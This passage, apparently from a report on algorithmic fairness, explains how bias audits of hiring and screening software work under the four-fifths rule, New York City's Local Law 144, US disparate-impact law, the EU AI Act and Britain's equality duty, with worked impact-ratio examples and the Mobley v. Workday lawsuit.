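A system also affects the records that people will later use to judge it. In the earlier example of a city with equal fraud in the north and south, an office investigated 600 people in the north and 200 in the south, and recorded 60 and 20 cases of fraud. If it divides next year's 800 investigations in proportion to recorded fraud, it will again investigate 600 people in the north and 200 in the south. The new records will seem to confirm the old ones, and this can go on indefinitely. Retraining software on the records each year would not correct the imbalance, because the error is in where the office looks.

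The random audits described earlier can break the loop if they cover the whole city. The office should also record the reason for every investigation so that analysts can later separate the random ones from the targeted ones.

In hiring, the feedback can remove people from the data. Older workers who never hear back may stop applying, and the employer's selection rates will cover only those who kept trying. Organisations should therefore compare their applicants with the population they are supposed to serve, as well as comparing the groups within their own records. Galdón-Clavell checked Barcelona Activa's records against the city's labour force survey and found that the records included nobody aged 55 or over, which no ratio of selection rates could have revealed.

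## Bias audits required by law

Galdón-Clavell could follow Barcelona's candidates from stage to stage because the agency shared its records. Organisations that prefer to keep their records private may still have to share them, because some laws require them to test for bias and a lawsuit can force them to hand over evidence.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers usually judge a gap in selection rates by the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies have generally treated a group's selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disadvantage that the employer should explain. California's fair employment agency used the 80 per cent figure in the early 1970s, and federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

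The four-fifths rule has never been the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. The rule does not account for sample size, and its result can depend on which outcome the tester counts. Suppose a screening test passes 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women. The impact ratio is 0.92, above the 0.8 threshold, yet the test rejects women at five times the rate of men.

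### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

A low ratio is only the start of a legal case. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the three steps that courts generally follow under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination:

1. The applicant shows that a neutral practice, such as a screening tool, puts a protected group at a disadvantage.
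2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant shows that the employer could have met the same need, without undue hardship, by using a less discriminatory alternative.

The third step is difficult when the practice is a large AI model. The applicant would seemingly have to train another model that performs as well with a smaller gap. That takes computing power and expertise, as well as training data that the vendor may withhold as a trade secret.

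Cen and colleagues propose a cheaper way to show that an alternative exists without building it. For models of a given size, there is a limit to how far anyone can shrink the gap in selection rates without making the predictions worse. If the disputed model falls well short of that limit, a fairer model with equally good predictions must be possible. The applicant can estimate the limit as follows:

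1. The applicant obtains test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data went into training it.
2. The applicant trains as few as seven small models and measures each one's accuracy and gap.
3. A formula fitted to those results predicts where the limit lies for a model as large as the disputed one.

The researchers tested the formula on synthetic data, and it held even when some of its assumptions were violated. They have not yet shown that it works on a real hiring tool. The applicant would still need the other side to hand over some data, and an employer could object that its business need was something other than accurate predictions, such as filling vacancies faster.

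### The federal retreat since 2025

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The FTC has since given up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the rules the office wants instead. Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, which would make the second step of a case very easy for them. Applicants would have to find an equally effective alternative and prove that the practice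 itself caused the disparity.

The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, where the four-fifths rule comes from. According to the National Law Review, its published timetable projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review.

The agency also proposed to stop collecting the reports in which companies break down their workforce by race and sex (EEOC, 2026). The commissioners approved publication of that proposal by two votes to one, according to the law firm Seyfarth. On 8 December 2026 the agency voted to drop the 60-year-old requirement, which covered tens of thousands of companies (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026).

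Disparate-impact law remains in force because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue under it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that such traditional civil rights law is one of the few tools available until Congress passes laws on AI.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected groups, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

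### Who has to audit in New York City

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

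New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, with its rules and guidance, applies to jobs based at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one. It covers tools used at any stage of screening, but not software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, so an employer can use an unaudited algorithm to decide who hears about a job.

The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The rules define this narrowly, as relying on the tool's output alone, weighing it more heavily than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score and an interview would therefore be exempt, unless it let the score overrule the interviewer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit.

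Auditors must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. They cannot work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor can commission an audit and share it with its customers, but the employer remains legally responsible.

### Working out an impact ratio

The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combination of the two. These are some of the combined groups in the city's own worked example:

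| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

White men have the highest rate of any combined group, so they are the reference group. The ratio for Black men is therefore (95 ÷ 226) ÷ (215 ÷ 412), or 0.806.

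If the tool had selected one fewer Black man, the ratio would have fallen just below 0.8. If it had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio for that group would have risen from 0.789 to about 0.90. The rules don't require confidence intervals or significance tests, so readers have to work out from the counts how easily a few selections could change a ratio.

An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the summary must still give the group's numbers and the reason for leaving it out. The city's example has 2,571 applicants, so this applies to any group of 51 people or fewer. The only ratio below 0.8 in the example is for a group this small, so the auditor would not have had to calculate it.

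Many tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. (They worked for Holistic AI, which sells such audits.)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, a man is nine times as likely as a woman to get an interview.

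### Pooled, invented and missing data

The audit should normally use records of real applicants. An employer can rely on pooled records from several employers if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs.

Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample but can hide one employer's problem. Suppose an employer's tool selects 30 of 100 white applicants and 15 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.5. If the auditor adds records from other employers whose tools selected 570 of 1,900 applicants from each group, the pooled ratio is 0.975, and the first employer could publish that figure on its website.

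Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found signs that some pooled data from multiple employers. Several companies' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical results. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

If the real records are too few for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city has not defined that phrase or set standards for test data. The auditor only has to explain where the data came from. About 16 per cent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In one case the auditor had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results gave no information about the hiring tool.

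The city does not let auditors infer race or sex from names and addresses. This avoids the errors in inferred labels described earlier, but it leaves many applicants out, and 83 per cent of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. In the city's example, 250 people have an unknown race or sex, while the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white ones. The reported ratio for Black applicants is about 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues suggest calculating how far the missing people could move it:

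1. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 170 ÷ 640, or 26.6 per cent, and the ratio 0.51.
2. If all 250 were Black and the tool selected them all, the rate would be 420 ÷ 640, or 65.6 per cent, and the ratio 1.27.

Neither extreme is likely. By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else.

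### What the city does not test

The required calculations cover only race, ethnicity and sex. They leave out age and disability, which matter a great deal in the lawsuit described below. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the scores predict job performance, so a tool that selected applicants at random would do very well in the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process.

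A bad result has no automatic consequence. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the law. Other discrimination laws still apply, but someone would have to bring a case under them.

The city also took its race and sex categories from the federal workforce reports that the EEOC has now voted to end. Auditors will still have the categories, but the city may need to define them itself.

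### Few audits and weak enforcement

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that theirs were exempt, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance".

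Almost all the results they found looked good, with about 96 per cent of the individual ratios above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, using a larger collection, reported that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both figures can be right because each audit contains many ratios. If every audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 56 per cent of audits would have at least one below that level.

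The published audits may also be unusually favourable. The fine for ignoring the law can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with a poor result may reasonably prefer to risk the fine rather than publish evidence that applicants could use in court.

Employers that break New York City's AI hiring law have faced little risk of being caught. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit (2024-N-6) of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

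The department mostly waited for complaints, but the system for receiving them hardly worked. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better complaint handling and closer reviews of audits, but it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit.

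The city has since passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which requires a study of how automated tools affect its own employees. That law does not change the audit requirements for other employers.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued the company in 2023. His case has grown to include claims that the software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

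In 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to pursue their age claims as a collective action, without deciding whether the software had discriminated against them.

Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports the next major ruling, from June 2026. Lin held that Workday could be liable under California law for screening done from its headquarters there, even when the applicants and jobs were elsewhere. She also allowed a claim that the software disadvantages disabled people by using signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

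According to Mills, Workday asked the court in November 2026 to break up the collective of more than 15,000 people, with a hearing set for 9 March 2027. If the company succeeds, people would have to pursue their claims individually, which would affect the evidence as well as the cost. One man's rejections could have many explanations, but thousands of applicants' scores could show whether the software tends to rank older people lower. But many employers used the software, so a pooled figure might hide differences between them, as it can in a New York audit.

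A lawsuit can force a company to produce records that auditors in New York have no right to see, but it is slow. More than three years after Mobley sued, the court still had not decided whether the software discriminates.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software for hiring, credit scoring and assessing welfare claims as high-risk. Companies that develop it must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. The data must adequately represent the people customers will use the system on, and take account of where and in what setting they will use it. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.

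After the sale, Article 72 still requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Organisations that use the system must monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess the system's likely effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

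These duties are much broader than New York's, but they may produce less public evidence. The Act doesn't set an impact ratio or require developers to publish results for each group. For hiring tools, developers assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. Regulators can demand the documents and data, and sometimes the source code.

The Act also has rules for testing a high-risk system on real people before it goes on the market. A regulator must approve the developer's plan, and the test can normally last up to six months, extendable once by another six. Participants must give informed consent, with an exception for law enforcement, and can withdraw. Amsterdam's welfare applicants did not have this choice. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Requiring consent may make the sample less representative, because people who volunteer to have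 software assess them may differ from those who refuse.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Galdón-Clavell notes. One reason was that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the technical standards. In October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The standards matter because the Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" without stating how many people from each group would be enough. Developers who follow an officially recognised standard can presume they meet the requirements it covers.

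### Britain's equality duty

The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies in Great Britain to give "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The courts applied this duty to software in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident who objected to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached the duty. The police had never checked, either directly or through someone independent, whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data because they were commercially confidential. The judges found the refusal understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of the duty, which they could not delegate. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, because the police had breached the duty by failing to check.

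The ruling gives public bodies a strong reason to demand evidence before they buy, because a vendor's assurance isn't enough. Essex Police's reliance on the unsupported claim about Corsight's software shows why this principle is useful. But the duty concerns the care a public body takes and doesn't specify a test, a sample size or a tolerable gap. A police force could commission a study, consider the results carefully and still deploy software with a known disparity. The duty also doesn't apply to most private employers.

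### How much an auditor can see

All these laws depend on what the person checking the system is allowed to see.

| Access | What it makes possible | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Matched pairs; error rates on the auditor's own cases | Real applicants, the thresholds in use, decisions by staff |
| Records of real cases | Selection rates at each stage; changes over time; overrides by staff | How the system would have treated a different application |
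| Internal access | Inspecting features and training labels; retraining with a different label | What staff do with the output, unless records are available too |

The hospital study that traced racial bias to a cost label required both records and internal access. But in New York, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's model or training data, according to Wright and colleagues. Galdón-Clavell cites Casper and others, who argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit.

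Queries are still the easiest kind of access to get, and each one costs money. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a way to use fewer of them. The auditor starts with a large set of texts whose correct answers and group labels are known:

1. The auditor submits a small sample to the system and records its scores.
2. The auditor trains two stand-in models that roughly reproduce those scores. One makes the gap between groups as large as it can, and the other makes it as small as it can.
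3. The auditor next submits the texts on which the two stand-ins disagree most.
4. The auditor repeats this until the two estimates of the gap are close together.

The researchers scored how reliably the system ranks a correct case above an incorrect one for each group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured the gap as the difference between the groups' scores. They compared their method with stratified sampling, which draws at random from each group.

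| System tested | Permitted average error | Queries, new method | Queries, stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with bias added on purpose | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector with bias added on purpose | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, identifying professions from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, identifying professions from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

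The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a system with a very large gap, about 0.14. GPT-4.1-mini is a more realistic target, and for it the saving was about fivefold at the stricter setting and small at the looser one. Its true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.05 would be larger than the gap.

The researchers could also check their estimates against a known gap, whereas a real auditor would have to trust the two stand-ins and would still need correct answers and group labels for the test cases. The method makes querying more efficient, but it doesn't show how an employer uses the system's answers.

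### Do compulsory audits help?

New York's audits arguably reassure people without informing them. One audit that Gerchick and colleagues examined used only test data and displayed every result in green, for "clear". Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" although the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit by that firm with a failing result. A vendor claimed that its audit ensured its screening features were free of any bias. Early news coverage made a similar mistake, saying the law required companies to prove that their software was unbiased.

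The argument for the legal requirement is that a bad public record is easier to criticise than a private one. Researchers could expose the random scores and missing data only because the law required the audits to be published online. More than half of those audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so the published results are not always favourable.

The law has also led some employers to avoid automated tools, even though the city was hardly enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is unclear whether this helped applicants. Those employers may have gone back to having recruiters read CVs, and the law doesn't require audits of recruiters' decisions.

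The evidence so far supports the critics' view of the audits and the supporters' case for publication. An applicant can learn very little from a New York audit about whether a particular employer's tool discriminates. But most of the faults come from the rules. The city could require each employer to report its own counts at the threshold it uses, alongside any pooled figures. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public archive, because some employers have replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

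Honest employers take a legal risk when they publish a poor audit result. Giving every audited employer immunity would remove that risk, but it would protect an employer that audited random numbers as fully as one that did a careful audit. Connecticut has chosen a middle course. It doesn't require audits, but its courts and civil rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone alleges discrimination, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. A judge can then ask whose data the auditor used and how many people were missing from it, and give a worthless audit no weight.
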